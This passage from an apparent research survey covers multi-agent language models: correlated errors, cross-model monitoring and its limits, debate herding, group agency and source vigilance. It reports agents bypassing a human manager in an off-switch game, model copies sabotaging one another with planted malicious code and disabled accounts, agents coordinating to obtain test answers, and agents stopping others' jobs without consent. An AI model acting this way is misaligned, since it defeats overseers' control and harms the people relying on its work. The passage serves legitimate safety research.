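σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent opinions is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

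n(eff) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 45 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 45/(1 + 44 × 0.5) = 45/23, or about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 45/5.4, or about eight. The table shows that adding more agents raises this number only slightly.

| Agents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

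However large the group, the number never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B that bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone. These agents could see the current price, which is a form of contact, but Llama agents that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the correlation was there before any contact. Different models that answered separately had an average correlation of 0.40.

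Begin and colleagues trace much of this to preference training, in which developers train a model to give the answers a judge prefers. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this step to 0.80 after it, and in a larger version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. They attribute the increase to the training concentrating a model's answers on the most preferred one.

A low effective number of independent votes makes voting less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models on the main test was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94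 per cent. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Some questions are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even among independent judges. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty explains only a small part of the original correlation. People did better by the same measure, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three main tests. But that comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

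The formula also relies on pairwise correlations, which don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three might be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, as independent models would be, but they could also all be wrong on a quarter of the questions or on none. In Chen's data, all the models failed together more than twice as often as a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted.

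People who work separately can make the same mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Sharing a model is no disadvantage if the model is good enough. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that several algorithms give more information than one, as long as that one is no better than any of them.

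### One model checking another

Operators often have one model check another's work, and treat agreement as a sign that the work is correct. The check fails when both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of this:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims.

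| Correlation | Both accept | First model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |

The two positive correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from different families and from the same family, using one way of reading verdicts from the models' internal states. In their tests on 15 open models, a checker from another family hardly helped, although the correlations suggest it should help a little. Both models in a pair accepted the same 8.9 per cent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same one, and a second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order. Accuracy matters more, because if each model in the example accepted only 10 per cent of false claims, both would accept the same 4.2 per cent even at a correlation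 of 0.36.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the error goes undetected.

Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

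### When a shared error meets contact

Sharing a model is most dangerous when the agents also influence one another. Suppose each instance of a model has a 60 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question. If the agents answer separately, that answer wins a majority 68 per cent of the time in a group of five and about 91 per cent of the time in a group of 45. Around 40 per cent of the agents would still disagree, though, which would warn an operator to check the result. If the agents read one another's answers and follow the majority, that disagreement disappears. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) uses "shared misconception" for a wrong answer that most agents start with and that debate then reinforces.

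Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how seeing one another's answers affects agents that share a model. Three copies of a small open model answered a question and then debated it. In the control, the same agents reconsidered the question for as many rounds without seeing one another's answers. After three rounds, the share of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than in the control, depending on the model. Debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers. When a group went from a two-to-one split to unanimity, it usually adopted the initial majority's answer.

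After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. These figures understate the loss from sharing a model because they exclude questions on which all three agents made the same mistake from the start.

Mistakes that agents share may matter more than cases where one agent gives in to the others. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 per cent of the errors to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. Correct agents yielding to a wrong consensus accounted for at most 18 per cent.

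A small initial error can grow into a consensus. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discuss which shares to buy. At a low temperature, a modest initial lean towards American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, while groups at higher temperatures resisted it better. A low temperature probably contributes both by making the agents' first answers more alike and by making each agent follow the majority more predictably.

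## Whether a group of agents can become a single mind

A group can be unanimous and still consist of separate agents that happen to give the same answer. Calling such a group a single mind could mean any of four things, from weakest to strongest:

- The agents hold the same opinion.
- The agents pursue the same goal, even if they do different things to reach it.
- The group makes joint decisions that none of its members made.
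- The group is a unified agent, with its own consistent beliefs and goals, and it acts on them.

Agents can come to share an opinion through contact with each other or because they have the same weights. An operator can give them a shared goal just by writing it into their instructions. Joint decisions and unified agency need more explanation, because it isn't obvious how a group could decide or want anything that its members don't.

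### Decisions that no member made

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups of people, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on both together. A group can be an agent without a brain of its own if its procedures keep its beliefs consistent enough to act on.

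Majority voting doesn't guarantee that a group's judgements will be consistent. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to install a software update. They agree that they should install it only if it fixes a fault and is safe.

| | Does it fix the fault? | Is it safe? | Should we install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
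| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. Majorities agree that the update fixes the fault and that it is safe, but a majority also says the group shouldn't install it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure gives complete and consistent answers for every combination of views if it treats all members equally and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

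The group can escape the dilemma by voting on the two conditions and deriving the conclusion from the results. It would then install the update although two of its three members are against it. If there is a third condition, such as cost, and each agent doubts a different one, each condition still passes by two votes to one, and the group installs an update that all its members would have rejected. A few lines of code that count votes are enough to produce this decision. The members' votes on the conditions still determine the outcome, but nobody could predict it by asking each agent whether to install the update.

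In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compared companies with AI systems. Both are non-human agents that affect society, so both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. He tentatively argued that some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as companies do. With a group of AI agents, the question could arise both for each member and for the group as a whole.

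*Cartesian Frames* (2021), a paper on the formal theory of agents, points out that rational agents might form an irrational group, and that irrational agents might form a rational one. It adds that a group can have options that its members lack. For example, two agents that each hold half of a password can together open an account that neither could open alone.

Copies of one model will rarely face the discursive dilemma, because it arises only when members disagree. When the copies all agree, the group has a consistent view, but it is the same view that each copy holds. Conformity therefore brings a group closer to having one opinion without giving it decisions of its own.

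### A bee swarm as one learner

When honeybees need a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and return to dance for them, dancing longer for better ones. Other bees follow a dance they come across. No bee has to compare all the sites, but the swarm usually ends up at a good one.

Soma and colleagues showed in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) that, in a standard model of this process, the whole swarm behaves like one reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries different options and becomes more likely to choose those that paid off. In the swarm, the share of bees that favour a site plays the part of the learner's probability of choosing it. In a simple version, the share changes like this:

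new share = old share × quality of the site / average quality of the sites the bees favour

Suppose half the bees favour site A, with a quality of 0.8, and half favour site B, with a quality of 0.4. The average quality is 0.6, so A's share rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or 67 per cent, and then to 80 and 89 per cent in the next two updates. A single learner that updated its probabilities by the same rule would follow the same path. A real swarm would deviate from that path by chance, but larger swarms would deviate less.

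The bees only imitate one another, so the learning happens in the swarm as a whole. The swarm is a very simple learner with no plans, and its only belief is a set of probabilities. The result shows that the same swarm can be accurately described both as many imitators and as one learner, but not that every group that can be described as an agent has a purpose of its own.

The swarm also learns only because bees dance longer for better sites, which attracts more followers to them. If bees danced equally long for every site, each site's share of followers would change only by chance. Groups that copy regardless of results, like the AI agents in He and colleagues' landscape search, learn little from their frequent copying.

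### Testing whether a group is more than its parts

Information theory offers a way to test whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins differ. An observer has to see both coins to work out whether the lamp is lit, and seeing only one doesn't help. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy. If two agents report the same coin, the second report is redundant.

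In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents made the same guess, the total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never hit a target such as 153. To succeed reliably, the agents had to behave differently from one another.

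One of Riedl's measures is:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X(k) now; V next)

V is the group's error (the total minus the target), and X(k) is agent k's guess. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Σ sums over the ten agents. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up.

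Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One gave only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Across the runs, S tended to be above zero with all three prompts. Chance alone would produce a pooled result this strong less than once in 10^16 tries. But only about 3.5 per cent of the runs passed the usual 5 per cent threshold individually, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. The test can therefore detect a faint pattern across hundreds of groups, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular group is integrated.

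The prompts did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. When agents were told to think about the others, they settled into more distinct roles, and their guesses better predicted the group's next error. Even then, three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl describes the change as turning individuals into a collective, which seems a strong claim about agents that each reacted to the same feedback. He also warns that synergy is not a sign of consciousness or sophisticated thought, since very simple systems have it too.

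Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose as a general criterion that a group's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Clones that act in step could not meet this criterion because they all supply the same information, but copies of one model could if their contexts led them to act differently. By this standard, herding makes a group less like a single mind, even though it makes the members' opinions more alike. However, researchers still disagree about how to calculate synergy, and some of the proposed methods rest on incompatible requirements.

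The 45 agents that Anthropic set to search for security flaws came to specialise in different flaws, which gave them the variety that synergy needs. Anthropic's researchers also asked them to review one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. But no agent's search depended on another's, so a flaw that one agent missed did not harm the others' work. The agents shared a goal and divided the labour, but they did not have to agree on anything larger than a single flaw.

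### Many agents turning at once

Agents can be dangerous together without being a single agent. Safety researchers have mostly worried about a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Anderson argues that they should worry more about "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave at about the same time. These agents may have no such goal and misbehave only in a particular situation, but if one instance does so, others in the same situation probably will too.

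Anderson describes two ways a group of agents could become a single mind. A bad idea could pass from agent to agent, or many agents could meet the same harmful feature in their surroundings, such as a file in a codebase that they all read. In both cases the group loses its ability to correct errors, because the agents that should catch a mistake are making it too. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a model from another family, though this hardly helped in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

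Agents with different roles don't necessarily stop one another from acting unethically either. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog simulated a consultancy and a software team using agents that communicated and worked towards a common goal. The groups' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. This may be because each agent saw only its own part of the task, and so had less chance to notice that the whole was wrong.

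The evidence on how ideas spread is more reassuring. In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and, according to Anderson, found the risks easy to mitigate at present. Anderson suggests this may be partly because the ideas that real agents would come up with and pass on are hard to simulate. That is a reasonable doubt about the experiment, but it isn't evidence that the ideas would spread.

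Agents might also spread an idea of what they are. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents began to call themselves a "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* cites research by Douglas and colleagues in which models identified with their weights, a single instance, a persona or a whole model family. A conversation with a user who held a particular theory of model identity was enough to shift them from one to another. The essay suggests that the agents' message board could have had the same effect, because agents there read messages from others that already spoke as a group. This is a guess about the incident, and agents that call themselves a swarm needn't act as one. The name could still matter, because Douglas and colleagues found that a model's choice of identity affected its behaviour.

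### Whether groups drift towards bigger goals

Anderson also argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they start from. The argument has three steps, called formation, drift and selection. Anderson admits that the Hugging Face incident gives "mixed evidence" for it.

An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to start or join a group, because it needs more computing power and access than it has. OpenAI's agents mostly looked for one another after they got stuck, which fits this account, but they were stuck on a test and were only trying to get the answers. The incident shows that agents look for help with hard tasks, whether or not their goals are ambitious. Anderson expects the link to ambition to grow stronger as agents improve, because only the most ambitious goals will still leave them stuck. That seems plausible for groups that agents form themselves,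 but it doesn't apply to groups that people set up.

Drift happens within the group. If members sometimes acquire new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence, so ambitious goals should spread furthest. OpenAI's agents showed no such drift and kept looking for test answers. Anderson says it is unclear whether an ambitious goal spreads more readily than a modest one when agents try equally hard to spread both. Conformity may also work against drift. An agent with a new goal is at first the only one that holds it, and in the naming game it usually took many committed agents to overturn a convention. A well-connected agent with a persuasive argument might need less support.

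Monitoring and accidents select among rogue groups by breaking some up, and those that remain will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson concludes that the surviving groups will also be more ambitious, but a group could be extremely persistent about something as modest as getting the answers to a test. The second message board may not be evidence that a group survived, since instances of the same model with the same problem could have invented the same solution twice. Accounts of the incident will also enter the training data of later models, which could make them more likely to form such groups, though Anderson doesn't expect a large effect.

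The least cautious agents can also come to dominate without any group goal. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, more captains may ignore the next warning. The same could happen among AI agents that compete for work, even if most start out well behaved.

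### Correctable alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they have to consider each other.

Their model builds on a game for one agent that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. If it is unsure whether the action would do good, it has a reason to wait, because the human will usually stop a harmful one. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how erratically the human decides. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, if:

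|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

When σ and β are both 1, an agent waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents under the same manager each control one advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign were off, each agent would ask the manager, since 0.48 is just within the limit. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives agent 1's expected value, followed by agent 2's.

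| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 1 asks, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, and agent 1 expects that campaign to lose money. Agent 1 therefore does better by launching, whether agent 2 asks (0.41 against 0.39) or launches (−0.10 against −0.18). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both bypass the manager, although each would have had an expected payoff of about 0.4 if both had asked.

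The margins in this example are tiny, and the result depends on agents that disagree, can't communicate and have a manager who often chooses badly. If the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that are corrigible alone would stay corrigible together. Agrawal and colleagues say that the problem appears under many other ways of combining the values. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe two nations whose AI systems must respond to a cyber threat. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are stable, so the systems could stay corrigible if each could count on the other to wait.

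In the advertising example, the agents bypass the manager because they are not a single mind. A single agent with agent 1's beliefs and control of both campaigns would get the highest expected value, 0.49, by asking the manager about the first and scrapping the second.

### Copies that fought one another

Copies of the same model can sabotage one another, which suggests that shared weights are not enough to make agents a single mind. Anthropic's researchers gave three instances of the same model access to a shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the instances soon treated one another as saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage of their own. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's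 work.

The researchers ran this 120 times for each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

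In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the codebase. This was a joint decision in something like List and Pettit's sense, and it overrode the losers' instructions. But the agents still had separate interests. In one run, the agent that wanted Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

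Agents can also behave alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players do better overall if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Anthropic's agents could communicate while playing this game, but they still all cheated at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

The groups that built a fantasy game had a common goal, but many of them hardly worked together. The 80-agent groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on two of the newer models mostly worked in separate files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

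Larger groups can also find it harder to agree on a simple fact. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent saw a small piece of a flag and the group had to identify the whole flag. Sixteen agents recognised the French flag, but 64 agents split between France and Peru, and neither side changed its answer.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between one mind and many. The study simulated groups of people who each wanted something from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, a single agent called the coordinator served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

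The table gives results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the queue for merging code, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
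|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator met one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so.

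More communication did not always help. In the clinic runs where both were tested, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages did better than teams that could (81.0 per cent compared with 69.5). The teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes. Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5 either. In 80 per cent of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end but still hadn't booked the appointment.

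These results don't show that several agents must do worse than one. The experiments deliberately gave the agents' users different aims, so the agents had reason to work towards different ends. Simple changes also closed much of the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams reached 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's original score. For teams sharing a computing budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised scores above the coordinator's with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. The lead probably helped more here than the chief executive did in the fantasy game because the main task was to decide whose work came first.

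The personal assistants had a more basic problem, which was that an agent could place an order or booking before reading its messages. In 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but the request was in that agent's context at the time in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed runs by Opus 5 teams, blocking the agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. The teams met the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the block.

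## How well agents tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

An agent that has read its peers' messages still has to decide which of them to believe. The ability to do this well is known as epistemic vigilance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people need it because they learn so much from others, whose interests rarely match their own exactly. A vigilant listener can check three things:

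- the content of a message, by comparing it with what the listener already knows
- the source's record, meaning how often it has been right on such matters before
- the source's interests, meaning whether it gains by misleading the listener

A friend who knows Japanese prints is usually a good guide to them, for example, but less so when she is selling one.

People can be vigilant without distrusting each other. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people pass close to strangers without worry because everyone watches where the others are going. Children learn vigilance early. In versions of Asch's experiment, most three-year-olds relied on what they saw rather than on a series of false answers from others.

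### Measuring discrimination

An agent can tell good sources from bad ones if it follows the good ones more and the bad ones less. An experiment in which the peers are always wrong can't measure this, because an agent that ignores everybody gets a perfect score. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, therefore had simulated users challenge seven models both when the models were right and when they were wrong. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

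d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of cases in which the agent gives way when the challenger is right, and F is the share in which it gives way when the challenger is wrong. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling right challengers from wrong ones, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to give way to any challenger.

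Suppose an agent accepts 84 per cent of right corrections and 50 per cent of wrong ones. After a warning to be careful, it accepts 50 per cent of the right ones and 16 per cent of the wrong ones. The warning has made the agent less willing to accept corrections in general (c rises from −0.5 to 0.5), but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones (d′ stays at about 1). A test with only wrong corrections would still show a large improvement.

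Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Basta and colleagues also told the models to change an answer only if re-examining the question or checkable evidence supported the change. This instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and it improved discrimination in only one of the seven. When users cited a publication, which the models could not look up, five models gave way more readily and four discriminated less well. Models may treat peers differently from users, whom developers train them to help.

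### Four scouts and a liar

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude models could work out that one of their sources was lying. In each run, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, which gave partly overlapping reports on different parts of that world, such as how fast a route was. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions, and nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

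Because the scouts' reports overlap, a listener can catch the liar. Suppose two scouts report that traffic on the north road is moving at 20 kilometres an hour and a third reports 60, while all the reports on the south road give 30. A listener that averages the reports estimates 33 for the north road and wrongly takes it. A listener that notices the contradiction discards the third scout's report and takes the south road. If the third scout later disagrees with another scout about a different road, the listener can use the earlier false report to decide which of them to believe.

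The researchers compared the models with two simple policies that resemble these listeners. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, and "learn who lies" ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing from the start who was lying, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

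A listener could score well without being vigilant, because the honest scouts outnumbered the liar. In the example, a listener that believed the majority would also have taken the south road. The scouts also had no apparent interests, so the listener could judge them only by what they said and how accurate they had been. A liar that told the truth until an important decision would be harder to catch than one that lied at a fixed rate.

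### Facts that only one member knows

Following the majority fails in a hidden profile task, such as the choice between two apartments in *Consilience*. In such a task, the facts that all members know favour a wrong option, and the group can find the best one only by pooling what its members know individually. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced these tasks in 1985.

Anthropic's researchers gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property and then voted. In 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85 per cent of the time with Mythos 5 and 17 to 36 per cent of the time with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose it nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would win a majority in 31 per cent of runs, so discussion among the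 other models was of little use or did harm.

People also find these tasks hard. *Consilience* cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found that human groups spend more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member knows, and choose correctly less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden profile tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

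- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

No single fact rules out a destination, but together they suggest that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is unreliable. That leaves North Hill, because it also has a driveway.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people with all the facts. The gap for models is partly due to how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They generated most of them automatically and kept those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them.

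The researchers then tested whether the agents failed to share information or failed to use it. When every agent had to disclose all its facts in the first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the agents could use their peers' facts, but they usually hadn't shared the decisive ones. Prompting the agents to share everything was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks only from about 23 to 47 per cent.

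### Why more suspicion doesn't solve both problems

In both of Anthropic's experiments, one source may contradict the rest. In one experiment it is a scout that is lying, and in the other it is a group member that may have the decisive fact. Telling agents to be more suspicious of claims that nobody else supports should make them harder to deceive but more likely to dismiss that fact, and telling them to be more open should do the reverse. Anthropic's researchers conclude that turning "a simple dial" can't fix both failures. They point out that people's trust depends on the situation, and that institutions help to correct it. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

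The two failures are not exact opposites. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the agents mainly failed to bring up what they knew, and an agent can be suspicious of its peers and still tell them everything relevant. A listener can also consider the kind of disagreement. The lying scout contradicts others about something they also observed, whereas the lone group member adds a fact that nobody else had. This distinction stops helping once a liar learns to lie about things nobody else can see. The listener then has to rely on the source's record or interests, or find another way to check.

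Adding a dissenter to the group does not always help. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23 to 49 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, which had already been sharing their facts well, fell from 89 to 31 per cent.

### Resistance and receptivity

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo gave 23 open models the usual conformity test, with four peers who all disagreed with the model's first answer. They measured the trade-off between resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

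The table gives the average percentages on MMLU, the test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| One of the four peers gives a different, wrong answer | 76.4 | 55.9 |
| "Focus only on the question" | 80.0 | 53.8 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4 | 50.1 |
| Change the answer only for a specific reason | 79.8 | 48.9 |
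| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 | 44.3 |
| Work through the question step by step first | 77.5 | 61.8 |

Across the averages in the first six rows, receptivity falls roughly linearly as resistance rises. The same happened on a graduate-level science test and a factual recall test. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all of them on the other tests, so the trend is not just an effect of averaging.

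Giving up some receptivity for more resistance can still be worthwhile if bad advice is common enough. The instruction to reconsider raised agents' resistance to wrong peers by 7.9 points and lowered their receptivity to right peers by 15.3 points, so it improves accuracy only if right agents meet wrong peers at least 1.9 times as often as wrong agents meet right peers.

The instructions had little chance of doing better, because the models had to answer immediately with a single letter. A model told to reconsider the question could not work through it again, and could only lean more towards its first answer. Only in the last row could models reason before answering. In the 20 subjects where an answer can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7 to 77.9 per cent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 per cent. Reasoning made no clear difference in the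 37 subjects that depend on recall, and on the other two tests its results fell on or near the line.

Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects only after they had seen the pattern, although an independent rater agreed on 56 of the 57. A bigger problem is that they never tested reasoning without peers. A model that gave a wrong answer in haste might have corrected it just by thinking, and that would count as receptivity in the experiment. Reasoning did move the models off the line, but perhaps only because they solved more questions themselves, not because they judged their peers better.

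Other results from the same experiment suggest that the models judged their peers poorly. The models were less persuaded by peers who said they were absolutely certain than by peers who simply gave the answer, which is a sensible reaction to unsupported confidence. But wrong peers were slightly more persuasive when they added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Hussain and Nielbo think the models treated this phrase as evidence, though it gives no reason to prefer the answer.

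### What an agent's knowledge of itself can filter

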